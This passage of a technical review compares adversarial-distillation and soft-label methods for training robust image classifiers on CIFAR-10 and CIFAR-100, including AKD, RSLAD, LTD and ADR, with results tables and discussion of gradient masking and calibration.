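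With standard or weakly robust teachers, AKD had higher clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy than RSLAD. AKD beat RSLAD on both measures only with the fully robust teacher, and only slightly. The teacher's output at x′ therefore seems worth using mainly when the teacher can resist the attack.

### Standard teachers since 2025

Later work suggests that standard teachers are more useful than the 2022 results implied. In *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, Zhou and Pei (2025) tested five existing soft-label methods, each with a standard teacher. On ResNet-18, accuracy under PGD fell from 51.71% to between 45.80% and 50.80%, depending on the method. On WideResNet-34-10, a much larger network, it rose from 56.83% to between 58.22% and 60.65%. Clean accuracy fell with four of the five methods on the smaller network and rose with four of the five on the larger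 one.

Their explanation is that a standard network learns more of the features that identify a class. In adversarial training, a newly learned feature is at first easy to attack, so using it can raise the loss on images that the network already classifies by another feature. The network may therefore never learn the new feature and so misclassify images that show only that feature. A standard teacher's output on the clean image encourages the student to learn such features anyway, but that output may be too hard for a small student to match.

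Zhou and Pei designed a method to make the teacher easier to follow. The student starts from the teacher's weights. Its target for the attacked image is the teacher's output on the clean image, softened at T = 5. A second loss term, with weight β, penalises differences between the student's outputs on the clean and attacked images. The loss doesn't use one-hot labels. They report results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

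| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels | 83.92% | 51.71% | 43.77% |
| TRADES | 82.40% | 53.84% | 48.72% |
| Standard teacher, β = 0 | 86.54% | 54.23% | 50.01% |
| Standard teacher, β = 6 | 83.45% | 56.80% | 51.87% |

At β = 0, the student beat one-hot training on both clean and robust accuracy, so even a small student can benefit from a standard teacher. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the soft labels. Removing the teacher's term at β = 6 lowered clean accuracy by 1.25 points and PGD accuracy by 1.46, and starting from random weights reduced accuracy by almost as much. Temperature mattered more, since PGD accuracy at T = 1 was 53.40%, lower than the 55.34% without the teacher's term. None of these results has error bars, and the comparison of network sizes used only PGD, which can overstate robustness.

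In the 2025 method, the teacher does not see attacked images and its output is softer, which avoids two features of AKD that seem to have caused problems in 2022. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) also keeps its standard teacher away from attacked images. The standard teacher supplies soft labels for clean images, and a robust teacher supplies them for attacked ones.

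However, a standard teacher can be a poor choice even on clean inputs. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) concerns certified accuracy, the share of images for which a proof rules out any successful attack. Its student learns from the teacher's internal features on clean images, not from the teacher's probabilities. Replacing the robust teacher with a standard one markedly lowered the student's certified accuracy. With a robust teacher on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, features from clean images worked better than features from attacked images. This is evidence against evaluating the teacher at x′ as a general rule, although it comes from a different kind of training.

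### A robust teacher

α could safely be much higher when the teacher was adversarially trained. In the CIFAR-10 sweep by Maroto and colleagues, robust accuracy peaked at a high α below 1, so giving the ground-truth labels a small weight still helped. The next table gives their results for ResNet-18. "One-step" teachers were trained against an attack that takes a single gradient step and so needs less compute.

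| Dataset | Teacher | α | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | – | 84.22% | 46.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | One-step | 0.5 | 83.80% | 47.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.5 | 83.13% | 47.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.75 | 82.70% | 47.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | – | 56.91% | 19.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | One-step | 0.5 | 58.38% | 23.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 0.5 | 57.74% | 23.59% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 0.75 | 56.87% | 24.61% |

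On CIFAR-10, the best student gained 0.67 points of robust accuracy over the baseline and lost 1.52 points of clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.17 points between runs, so the gain is probably real, although the baseline has no error bar. Differences between the α = 0.5 and α = 0.75 rows can't be attributed to the mixing weight alone, because the teachers stopped at epoch 20 for α = 0.5 and at epoch 30 for α = 0.75.

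A later measurement helps explain why a high α did no harm here. Lee and Chung trained students from several robust teachers on CIFAR-10, attacked the students on their training images, and gave the attacked images to the teachers. The teachers classified more than 94% of them correctly, even among the images on which their output was least certain. At α = 0.75, the teacher's output overrides the label when it gives another class a probability more than 0.33 above that of the labeled class. This can happen wrongly only on images the teacher misclassifies, which were fewer than 6% in these tests. Lee and Chung used RSLAD students, so the share may differ for AKD.

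The CIFAR-100 gain looks far larger, at 4.94 points. Maroto and colleagues suggest that soft labels carry more information there because many of the classes are similar. Robust overfitting may be a simpler explanation. Their baseline of 19.67% is close to the 19.75% that Dong and colleagues measured for a ResNet-18 at the end of one-hot training. Early stopping alone gave them 24.79%, slightly more than the best AKD student. The two groups trained differently, so the match could be a coincidence, but without an early-stopped baseline we cannot attribute the full 4.94 points to the soft labels.

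A teacher can also train against attacks that are too strong. With teachers adversarially trained at ε = 16/255, the CIFAR-10 student at α = 0.75 had 47.43% robust accuracy, about the same as before, but its clean accuracy fell to 76.76%. Lowering α to 0.5, which gives the label more weight, brought clean accuracy back to 82.15% and left robust accuracy at 47.25%. However, the two students also learned from teachers stopped at different epochs.

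### Separating the mixture from the teacher

Most of the ResNet-18 results compare training on a mixed target with training without a teacher, so they do not show how much the one-hot label adds to distillation. The experiments on WideResNet-28, a larger network, include students trained at α = 1. The teachers were trained with a strong 2021 recipe that combines weight averaging, images from a generative model, and data augmentation that blanks out a square of each image. The students were trained with the same recipe and the mixed target. The last column gives the difference between accuracy under twenty-step PGD and under AutoAttack.

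| Dataset | Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No teacher | 87.78% | 61.60% | 58.18% | 3.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | α = 1 | 88.09% | 62.58% | 60.55% | 2.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | α = 1, teacher stopped at epoch 100 | 87.41% | 61.47% | 59.97% | 1.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | α = 0.8 | 88.40% | 63.19% | 61.23% | 1.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | No teacher | 61.98% | 31.88% | 29.58% | 2.30 |
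| CIFAR-100 | α = 1 | 61.86% | 33.43% | 30.58% | 2.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | α = 0.8 | 62.18% | 33.19% | 30.67% | 2.52 |

On CIFAR-10, distillation alone raises AutoAttack accuracy by 2.37 points, and giving a fifth of the target to the one-hot label adds another 0.68, for a total gain of 3.05. On CIFAR-100, distillation alone adds 1.00 point and mixing adds only 0.09, or nine of the 10,000 test images. Mixing also raises clean accuracy by about 0.3 points on both datasets.

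None of these rows has an error bar. If the larger network varied between runs about as much as ResNet-18 did with a robust teacher, the 0.68-point gain would exceed that variation but the 0.09-point gain would not. The evidence that adding the ground-truth label improves on a robust teacher alone therefore comes mainly from one pair of CIFAR-10 results and the ResNet-18 sweep.

The choice of attack changes some of these conclusions. On CIFAR-10, learning from the teacher alone gained 0.98 points under PGD and 2.37 under AutoAttack. PGD overestimated the baseline's robustness more than the students', so here the soft labels did not create a false gain by making gradients harder to follow. On CIFAR-100, the gain was larger under PGD (1.55 points) than under AutoAttack (1.00), and mixing in the ground-truth label lowered PGD accuracy by 0.24 points. The student of the early-stopped CIFAR-10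 teacher was slightly less robust than the baseline under PGD, but 1.79 points more robust under AutoAttack.

### Where the results stand now

In 2022, Maroto and colleagues improved on their own version of a leading recipe and claimed to have surpassed the state of the art, but their version scored lower than the published one. On CIFAR-10, their teacher reached 58.18% robust accuracy, while RobustBench lists the 2021 WideResNet-28-10 trained with the recipe at 60.73%. Their best student reached 61.23%, half a point above the published model, but another 2021 network with the same architecture, trained on 100 million synthetic images, had already reached 63.38%. On CIFAR-100, their best student reached 30.67%, below the 32.06% that RobustBench lists for the published model.

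Robust accuracy has since risen well beyond these figures. In April 2026, the best WideResNet-28-10 reached 67.73% on CIFAR-10, and the top-ranked model reached 73.71%. On CIFAR-100, the best WideResNet-28-10 reached 39.18% and the top-ranked model 42.66%. All four networks trained on at least 20 million synthetic images, so the comparison does not measure the value of soft labels. Because current models are so much more robust, a method's gain over a 2022 baseline is weak evidence of how much it would improve them.

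MeanSparse modifies the activation functions of the leading CIFAR-10 network without retraining, which raised its AutoAttack accuracy to 75.28%. An attack adapted to that change then lowered the accuracy to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks the modified network second. In July 2026, Bunzel still named the modified network the most robust model, using the 75.28% figure. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks the unmodified network first.

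The highest achievable score is probably below 100%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* estimates from a small human study that people would score about 90% on images attacked with AutoAttack. The original label no longer fits roughly 10% of the images. The benchmark keeps the original labels, so a method that labeled those images by how they now look would be marked wrong.

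### Stopping the teacher early and combining teachers

To separate the teacher's effect from that of mixing, Maroto and colleagues set α = 1 and trained ResNet-18 students from teachers stopped at different epochs. The students' robust accuracy was highest when the teacher was stopped partway through training, but stopping early also lowered their clean accuracy. The same happened with RSLAD, and with a large WideResNet-28 teacher and a ResNet-18 student. With a standard teacher, the best stopping point came earlier, probably because standard training converges faster.

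Maroto and colleagues suggest three reasons why training the teacher for too long can hurt the student. Late in training, the teacher memorises individual images instead of learning new features. It also becomes more confident, which leaves less information in the probabilities of the wrong classes, and it may begin to suffer from robust overfitting. The experiment does not separate these causes. On WideResNet-28, stopping the teacher early lowered the student's robust accuracy from 60.55% to 59.97%, which Maroto and colleagues attribute to the data augmentation delaying memorisation. Mixing in the one-hot label still improved the student in that setting, so it must do more than make up for a teacher that trained for too long.

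Averaging the soft labels of several teachers also helped. The next table compares one teacher with four that differed only in their random starting weights. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Dataset | Teacher training | One teacher | Four teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard, α = 0.5 | 86.28%, 44.63% | 86.91%, 45.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | One-step | 83.80%, 47.05% | 84.05%, 47.51% |
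| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 82.70%, 47.66% | 82.96%, 47.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard, α = 0.5 | 61.90%, 21.23% | 63.11%, 21.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | One-step | 58.38%, 23.44% | 58.79%, 24.64% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 56.87%, 24.61% | 58.34%, 24.93% |

Four teachers give higher clean and robust accuracy than one in every row. At α = 0.5, the ensemble improves robust accuracy by about one percentage point. The main comparison in the 2022 paper seems to show standard ensembles lowering robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, to 43.36%, but it compares a single teacher at α = 0.5 with an ensemble that apparently had a higher mixing weight.

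The students likely improved because averaging cancels some of the random error in the individual soft labels, which gives the student a better target. The ensemble itself was no harder to attack. An average of four adversarially trained networks had 52.74% accuracy under seven-step PGD, compared with 53.56% for one network. The ensemble scored higher under AutoAttack, 51.58% to 46.99%, but Maroto and colleagues did not trust that result because the attack that uses only the model's outputs had no effect on the ensemble.

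The paper estimates that training against the one-step attack takes twice as much compute as standard training and that seven-step PGD takes eight times as much, so four one-step teachers take as much compute as one PGD teacher. On CIFAR-10, the student of four one-step teachers had 1.35 points more clean accuracy than the PGD teacher's student and 0.15 points less robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy was 1.92 points higher and its robust accuracy was the same. An ensemble can also combine standard and robust teachers. Increasing the robust teachers' share of the average smoothly traded the student's clean accuracy for robustness.

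### What happened to confidence

Maroto and colleagues measured confidence by the average entropy of each network's output on the CIFAR-10 training images. Throughout training, AKD students had higher entropy than their teachers, whether the teachers were standard or robust. This fits the calculation showing that a softer target gives the logit margin a finite optimum.

Higher entropy means the student is less confident, but not necessarily better calibrated, since an underconfident student also has high entropy. Showing that calibration improved would require comparing confidence with accuracy on test images, and the researchers report no such comparison.

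In a second experiment, the researchers examined how the student's confidence differed from the teacher's on easy and hard images. They kept only two CIFAR-10 classes, cars and airplanes, and scored each image's difficulty by its average cross-entropy over training. The easiest airplanes appeared against plain blue skies, while the hardest had cluttered backgrounds. They then compared the probabilities that the teacher and student assigned to the correct class on test images. With a robust teacher, the student was slightly less confident than the teacher on the easiest images and more confident on the hard ones. The increase was larger on attacked images than on clean ones.

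This pattern appeared with the teacher's soft labels alone, so mixing did not cause it. Adding the one-hot label raised the correct class's probability on all images, especially the hard ones. The best results came at α = 0.3. Part of the increase follows from the mixed target, which gives the annotated class (1 − α)(1 − q) more probability than the teacher does, where q is the teacher's probability for that class. At α = 0.3, that adds 0.035 for an easy image with q = 0.95 and 0.42 for a hard one with q = 0.4. This increase would be largest at α = 0, where the teacher's labels are not used, so the teacher must still have contributed to the student's performance on new images.

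The best weight here is far below the 0.75 or 0.8 that worked best with all ten classes. One reason may be the measure, since giving the ground-truth label a larger share directly raises the target probability of the correct class, which does not always change the prediction. Another may be that, with only two classes, the teacher's soft labels carry less information because they cannot show which wrong class an image resembles most. With a standard teacher, mixing affected results on attacked images much as it had in the ten-class sweep, and the student was robust only at low values of α.

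Maroto and colleagues measured entropy and class probabilities in these experiments, but not the Lipschitz constant of any teacher or student. Their results support the claim that AKD lowers confidence, but do not show whether it makes the network less sensitive to its input.

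## Distillation that keeps the label separate or leaves it out

In their WideResNet experiments, Maroto and colleagues compared a mixed target with the teacher's output alone. Other distillation methods allow further comparisons because they either use the one-hot label only on the clean image or leave it out of the training loss.

*Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) introduced ARD to give small networks the robustness of large ones. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) introduced RSLAD, which uses no labels. *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2021) proposed introspective adversarial distillation (IAD), which adjusts its reliance on the teacher for each image. *LTD* (Chen and Lee, 2021) softened a standard teacher's output at a fairly low temperature. *DARD*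 (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) averaged two of the teacher's outputs. The table compares these methods with AKD, the mixed target of Maroto and colleagues.

| Method | Target for the clean image x | Target for the attacked image x′ | What the attack raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| AKD | none | Label mixed with the teacher's output on x′ | Loss against the label |
| ARD | Label (usually switched off) | Teacher's output on x | Loss against the label |
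| RSLAD | Teacher's output on x | Teacher's output on x | Distance from the teacher's output on x |
| IAD | Label (switched off on CIFAR) | Teacher's output on x, and the student's own output on x | Loss against the label |
| LTD | Standard teacher's softened output on x | Student's own output on x | Loss against the label |
| DARD | none | Average of the teacher's outputs on x and x′ | Loss against the label |

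The DARD row follows the paper's description, which doesn't match the paper's printed formula. The formula has a term that trains the student on clean images with one-hot labels.

In ARD, RSLAD, IAD and LTD, the teacher's soft label comes from the clean image, so an attack cannot corrupt it. The student can still inherit the teacher's mistakes on clean images.

### The label on the clean image

Goldblum and colleagues usually set α = 1 in ARD, so the label is used only in the attack. They trained a MobileNetV2 student, a small network designed for phones, with a WideResNet-34-10 teacher that had been trained with TRADES. On CIFAR-10, the student reached 50.42% accuracy under 20-step PGD, versus 46.90% for the same network after one-hot adversarial training. These 2019 tests predate AutoAttack, but Zi and colleagues later confirmed that ARD also beats one-hot training under that attack.

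Suppose the teacher outputs (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) for a clean image whose label is the first class. The attack lowers the student's probability for the first class, and the training step then pulls the student towards the second class, with no term in the loss to correct the teacher's error.

Setting α below 1 in ARD reintroduces the ground-truth label, but only for the clean image. With the same teacher and student, robust accuracy fell to 46.28% at α = 0.95 and 25.18% at α = 0.7, while clean accuracy rose from 82.63% to 84.7% and then 90.57%. AKD students, however, did well at α = 0.75 or 0.8. The methods differ because lowering α to zero turns AKD into standard adversarial training, but turns ARD into ordinary training on clean images, which gives almost no robustness.

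Zhu and colleagues tested the label in both positions, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a teacher with the same architecture.

| Training loss | Clean | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher only (ARD) | 83.13% | 51.36% |
| Teacher, plus label on the clean image | 85.94% | 48.58% |
| Teacher, plus label on the attacked image | 82.66% | 51.72% |

The last row uses a mixed target, and the teacher is also given the attacked image. It is 0.36 points more robust than ARD, while putting the label on the clean image lowers robustness by 2.78 points. The weights may differ between rows, and none of these results has an error bar or an AutoAttack score. Goldblum and colleagues also tried adding the label on the attacked image and reported, without giving figures, that it reduced robustness. The benefit of mixing is therefore small enough to depend on the set-up, whereas a clean-image label clearly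 reduces robustness in both papers.

### No label at all

RSLAD leaves the label out of the attack as well as the training loss. The attack pushes the student's output away from the teacher's. If the teacher misclassifies a cat as a dog, the attack may move the student's prediction toward "cat", and the loss then trains the student to predict "dog" anyway, so the student can learn an error that persists under attack.

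Zi and colleagues tested students of much larger robust teachers in 2021. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoint.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels | 45.83% | 46.32% | 21.79% | 24.71% |
| TRADES | 49.23% | 47.17% | 23.94% | 24.16% |
| ARD | 49.19% | 48.34% | 25.65% | 25.53% |
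| IAD | 49.10% | 48.40% | 25.12% | 25.74% |
| RSLAD | 51.49% | 50.17% | 26.70% | 26.12% |

RSLAD was trained for 300 epochs and ARD for 200. Training ARD for 300 epochs brought it to 49.70% on ResNet-18 and cut RSLAD's lead from 2.30 to 1.79 points. Replacing only ARD's attack with RSLAD's gave 50.35%, and replacing only its training loss gave 49.94%. ARD probably ran with its usual α = 1, in which case its training loss had no label to remove. The comparison would then show the combined effect of removing the label from the attack, adding a clean-image term and lowering the temperature. It would not test mixing, which Maroto and colleagues did by putting the label back into RSLAD's training loss.

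Another control keeps the RSLAD procedure and changes the source of the soft labels. The next table gives the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Soft labels | Clean, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 85.67% | 47.88% | 43.92% |
| Standard teacher | 85.02% | 42.87% | 42.08% |
| Robust teacher | 83.38% | 51.49% | 51.32% |

The robust teacher beat label smoothing by 3.61 points at the best checkpoint and 7.40 at the last, so the softness of the labels alone cannot explain RSLAD's results. Dong and colleagues had not made this comparison. Label smoothing also did not prevent robust overfitting here. The standard teacher did worse than label smoothing, even though it was given only clean images.

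A later result suggests that this failure depends on how the student learns from the standard teacher. *Adversarial Training without Hard Labels* (Al-Najjar, Megyeri and Jelasity, 2024) uses a standard teacher, no labels in either the training loss or the attack, and a penalty on differences between the student's outputs on clean and attacked images. When the student matched the teacher's logits, a ResNet-18 reached 86.33% clean accuracy and 50.56% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. TRADES reached 84.09% and 50.26%. When the student matched probabilities instead, AutoAttack accuracy was 49.46%, below TRADES. A standard teacher's probabilities are close to one-hot, so its logits carry more information about the wrong classes.

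Zi and colleagues also changed which image they gave the robust teacher. Using the teacher's output on x′ as the target for x′ gave 51.26%, almost as good as the usual 51.49%. The result fell to 49.83% when the attack also compared the student with the teacher on x′, possibly because such an attack searches for images on which the two networks disagree and so misses images that fool both in the same way.

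### Other soft labels in place of the one-hot label

IAD addresses a problem that Zhu and colleagues observed during distillation, where the teacher correctly classified fewer of the images attacked to fool the student as training went on. They recommend trusting the teacher fully if it is right on both the clean and attacked versions of an image, partly if it is right only on the clean one, and not at all if it is wrong on both. They dismiss the fourth case, where the teacher is wrong on the clean image but right on the attacked one, reasoning that an attack can only make a wrong prediction worse. However, the attack targets the student, so the teacher's prediction could improve by chance.

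In practice, IAD replaces these categories with a continuous trust score, which is the teacher's probability for the annotated class on x′ raised to the power β. The version based on ARD keeps a weight of 1 on the teacher's loss term and adds a second term, weighted by one minus the trust score, that pulls the student's output on x′ towards its own output on x. IAD uses the label to compute the trust score, not as a training target.

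The main experiments use β = 0.1, which keeps the trust score high even when the teacher gives the right class a low probability. At a probability of 0.1, the trust score is 0.79 and the student's own output gets a weight of only 0.21. At 0.01, that weight is still only 0.37. If the teacher is wrong about the clean image, the student therefore still learns mainly from the teacher's mistake. The student's own output helps only if the student has already learned the right answer, so IAD leaves that output out early in training.

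In 2021, a ResNet-18 trained with IAD on CIFAR-10 reached 48.66% under AutoAttack with a teacher adversarially trained on one-hot labels, compared with 48.05% for ARD. With a TRADES teacher, the scores were 50.17% and 49.92%. These gains are small and reported without error bars. Raising β from 0.01 to 1, which greatly reduces the trust placed in the teacher, increased PGD accuracy from 51.49% to 52.64% but AutoAttack accuracy only from 48.26% to 48.61%. Adjusting trust for each image seems to matter little in this form. In tests by Zi and colleagues, IAD failed to beat ARD on ResNet-18, but their formula for IAD weakens the teacher's term as trust falls, and the published formula does not.

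DARD instead uses the teacher's output on the clean image to correct the teacher's output on the attacked image. If an attack changes the teacher's output from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the average of the two is (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), a tie between the first two classes. Mixing the attacked-image output equally with the one-hot label gives (0.65, 0.30, 0.05), a much stronger correction. If the teacher is wrong on both images, the average is wrong too.

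Zou and colleagues (2025) used DARD to train a ResNet-18 student from a ResNet-56 teacher. They reported 47.75% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.63% for one-hot adversarial training and 45.78% for ARD. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 23.44%, 20.85% and 21.54%, in the same order. DARD also trains against a new attack that uses a loss from image segmentation, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the averaged target. Adding clean images to the training raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.56% to 85.88% but lowered AutoAttack accuracy to 42.58%.

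### Sharpening the teacher instead of adding the label

LTD changes one part of TRADES, replacing the one-hot label for the clean image with a standard teacher's softened output. The student's temperature stays at 1.

A temperature of T = 5 worked best on CIFAR-10. This is low compared with values such as the T = 30 used in ARD, but it still softens the output of a standard CIFAR-10 classifier considerably, because at T = 1 such a classifier gives almost all the probability to one class. Compared with T = 30, T = 5 gives a sharper target without any one-hot term. Lowering α would also sharpen the target, but in a different way. In the example below, the first class is correct, and the teacher's logits are 10, 5 and 0 when it is right and 5, 10 and 0 when it is wrong.

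| Target | Teacher right | Teacher wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher at T = 30 | (0.39, 0.33, 0.28) | (0.33, 0.39, 0.28) |
| Teacher at T = 5 | (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) | (0.24, 0.67, 0.09) |
| T = 30, mixed with the label at α = 0.55 | (0.66, 0.18, 0.15) | (0.63, 0.21, 0.15) |

If the teacher is right, either lowering T to 5 or lowering α to 0.55 gives the correct class about two-thirds of the probability. Lowering T also makes the second class 2.7 times as likely as the third, while lowering α leaves that ratio at 1.2. If the teacher is wrong, lowering T strengthens its mistake, but lowering α corrects it.

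LTD probably doesn't need this correction because its teachers make few mistakes on clean images. They classify at least 94.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and should do better on their training images, so the student gets much of the label information from the teacher. When Chen and Lee tried a robust teacher, the student's clean accuracy fell below 82%.

They tested a range of teacher temperatures with WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10.

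| Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| LTD, T = 1 | 84.51% | 54.38% |
| LTD, T = 2 | 84.96% | 54.90% |
| LTD, T = 5 | 86.20% | 55.09% |
| LTD, T = 10 | 84.72% | 53.56% |
| LTD, T = 12 | 77.45% | 43.85% |
| LTD, T = 15 | 94.72% | 0.00% |
| LTD, T = 20 | 94.39% | 0.00% |

LTD beats TRADES by 1.30 points at T = 1, when the target is still close to one-hot, and by 2.01 points at T = 5, so softening the target added only 0.71 points. The training set-up may explain part of LTD's lead over TRADES. The TRADES figures are identical to those that Zi and colleagues give for their teacher, so they probably come from a published network and not from a new run with LTD's settings.

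The 2021 paper also combined LTD with adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network to withstand small changes to its weights as well as to its input. With the same architecture, this raised AutoAttack accuracy from 56.17% to 56.90% on CIFAR-10 and from 28.86% to 31.13% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, LTD alone reached 36.82% with a ResNet-50, compared with 34.96% for an earlier model.

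### Gradient masking

The main objection to soft targets is that they may only mask gradients, making them useless to an attacker while adversarial examples still exist near the input. Weak attacks then overstate the model's robustness.

Defensive distillation is the best-known case. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues trained a network at a high temperature on the soft labels of another network with the same architecture, then used it at a temperature of 1. They did not train it on adversarial examples. The network appeared to resist an attack that changes only a few pixels. Goldblum and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner broke the defence in papers from 2016 and 2017, under three measures of perturbation size.

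Chen and Lee attribute the apparent robustness to the change in temperature. Suppose a two-class network trained at T = 30 gives the wrong class a probability of 1.8%. Its logit margin after division by 30 is 4, so the undivided margin is 120. At T = 1, the wrong class's probability is about 10⁻⁵², which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The cross-entropy gradient then vanishes, although the decision boundary has not moved.

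Goldblum and colleagues distilled a standard ResNet-18 into another at T = 30, and the student had 0.0% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Plain PGD was enough to expose the weakness. The gradients did not vanish, possibly because the teacher had ordinary-sized logits for the student to match.

A mixed target limits the optimal margin, so it should make vanishing gradients less likely than one-hot labels do. But flat outputs can weaken PGD in another way. The attack's loss pushes up each wrong class's logit in proportion to that class's probability. For an output of (0.99, 0.008, 0.002), 80% of the push goes to the most likely wrong class, compared with 54% for (0.39, 0.33, 0.28). With more classes, an even larger share can go to classes the attack is unlikely to reach.

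In the IAD experiments, Zhu and colleagues increased the weight on the student's own output to a constant 4, which raised accuracy under PGD from 52.14% to 55.78%, but only from 50.74% to 51.29% under an attack that targets the logit margin directly. Training ARD at a temperature of 0.1 instead of 1 raised PGD accuracy from 51.36% to 55.81%, but they gave no result for a stronger attack, so that gain may not be real.

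AutoAttack tests for both problems with a scale-independent loss and a gradient-free attack. The next table gives percentage-point gains over one-hot adversarial training for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Tested by | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | Zi and colleagues | +2.94 | +3.36 |
| IAD | Zi and colleagues | +3.10 | +3.27 |
| RSLAD | Zi and colleagues | +5.13 | +5.66 |
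| IAD | Zhu and colleagues | +1.93 | +1.96 |
| ARD | Zou and colleagues | +1.03 | −0.85 |
| DARD | Zou and colleagues | +2.95 | +1.12 |

In both 2021 papers, the gains are at least as large under AutoAttack as under PGD, so gradient masking does not explain them. DARD loses more than half its gain under AutoAttack, and in the same 2025 tests, ARD is less robust than one-hot training.

Gradient-free attacks and transfer attacks, which use adversarial examples made on another network, don't use the defended model's gradients. Both use less information about the model than a direct gradient attack, so they should succeed less often. A model that they fool more often than the direct attack does probably has masked gradients. RSLAD passed both tests. Its ResNet-18 student had 54.24% accuracy under direct PGD, 57.90% under the gradient-free Square Attack and 64.11% under PGD examples transferred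 from a robust ResNet-50. It also remained more accurate than one-hot training, by 3.63 points under Square Attack and 3.27 under transfer.

Chen and Lee argue that LTD avoids gradient masking because the student uses the same temperature in training and afterwards. The AutoAttack results support this for teacher temperatures up to about 10. But at T = 15 and above, the student withstood almost every attack during training and failed against all of AutoAttack's, which Chen and Lee call gradient masking. Its clean accuracy of 94.72% is typical of a standard network, so the training attack had probably stopped producing useful adversarial examples. Keeping the student's temperature fixed does not prevent masking if the teacher's output is too flat.

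## Labels refined from the model's own predictions

Most of the distillation methods discussed so far need a pretrained teacher. Two methods published in 2024 instead take soft labels from the network being trained. Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification (ADR) uses a running average of the student's weights as the teacher and raises the mixing weight α during training. Self-Guided Label Refinement (SGLR) keeps α fixed and uses a running average of the student's predictions.

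### How confident robust models are

ADR's design is based on measurements of networks trained in the usual ways. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, Wu, Wang and Chen compared the output entropy of two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. Entropy is low when a network is confident.

On CIFAR-100 images, most of which belong to classes neither network had seen, the standard network stayed confident while the robust one was very uncertain on average. On CIFAR-10 images, the robust network's entropy tended to be high when it was wrong, but the standard network made mistakes at every level of confidence. The robust network's output changed little under a ten-step PGD attack, even when the attack succeeded.

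Wu and colleagues concluded that a training target should be soft and should be the same for every image within ε of the original. They also call robust models well calibrated, but they infer this from entropy and do not report calibration error. Adversarial training had lowered this network's confidence even without soft labels.

A larger comparison separates confidence from calibration. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, paired 71 robust models from RobustBench with standard networks of the same architectures. They define overconfidence o as the average confidence on wrong predictions, and underconfidence u as the average of one minus the confidence on correct predictions. If A is the accuracy, then

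o(1 − A) − uA = average confidence − A

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. It is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the robust models were consistently less overconfident but not always better calibrated, especially on clean images. The average ECE figures in the 2022 paper need caution because it reports 0.67 for standard CIFAR-10 networks on clean images, yet most of those networks are about 95% accurate and highly confident. ECE cannot exceed 0.1 if accuracy and average confidence are both at least 95%.

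A network also cannot be well calibrated on both clean and attacked images if it is equally confident on both. Wu and colleagues' baseline, a ResNet-18 trained on one-hot labels, correctly classifies 82.5% of clean images and 48.8% of attacked ones. If its average confidence were the same on both sets, its ECE would be at least 0.17 on one of them.

### How ADR builds a label

For each batch, ADR takes five steps:

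1. The teacher receives the clean image, and ADR softens its output q with temperature T.
2. ADR lowers α by the teacher's lead g, the difference between its highest probability and its probability for the annotated class. The result is αᵢ = α − g, or zero if g is larger than α.
3. The target is t = αᵢq + (1 − αᵢ)y.
4. A ten-step attack raises the student's cross-entropy with t, and the student trains on the attacked image with the same t.
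5. The teacher's new weights are 99.5% of its old weights plus 0.5% of the student's.

On CIFAR-10, T falls from 2.5 to 2 over 200 epochs and α rises from 0.7 to 0.95, both along a cosine curve. Wu and colleagues wanted a nearly uniform soft label early on, when the teacher has learned little, and a more informative one later. The fall in temperature contributes only a little to this, since a class whose logit is 2 higher than another's is 2.2 times as likely at T = 2.5 and 2.7 times as likely at T = 2. Growing differences between the teacher's logits probably matter more.

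The correction to α keeps the annotated class on top. When αᵢ is positive, the target gives the annotated class more probability than the teacher's preferred class by

(1 − αᵢ) − αᵢg = (1 − α)(1 + g) + g²

which is positive for any α below 1. When αᵢ is zero, the target is the one-hot label. Without the correction, a lead of 0.43 could override the label at the start of training, and a lead of just over 0.05 could do so at the end.

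Suppose an image is labelled "cat" and the probabilities are for cat, dog and deer. The table uses the CIFAR-10 settings at the start and end of training.

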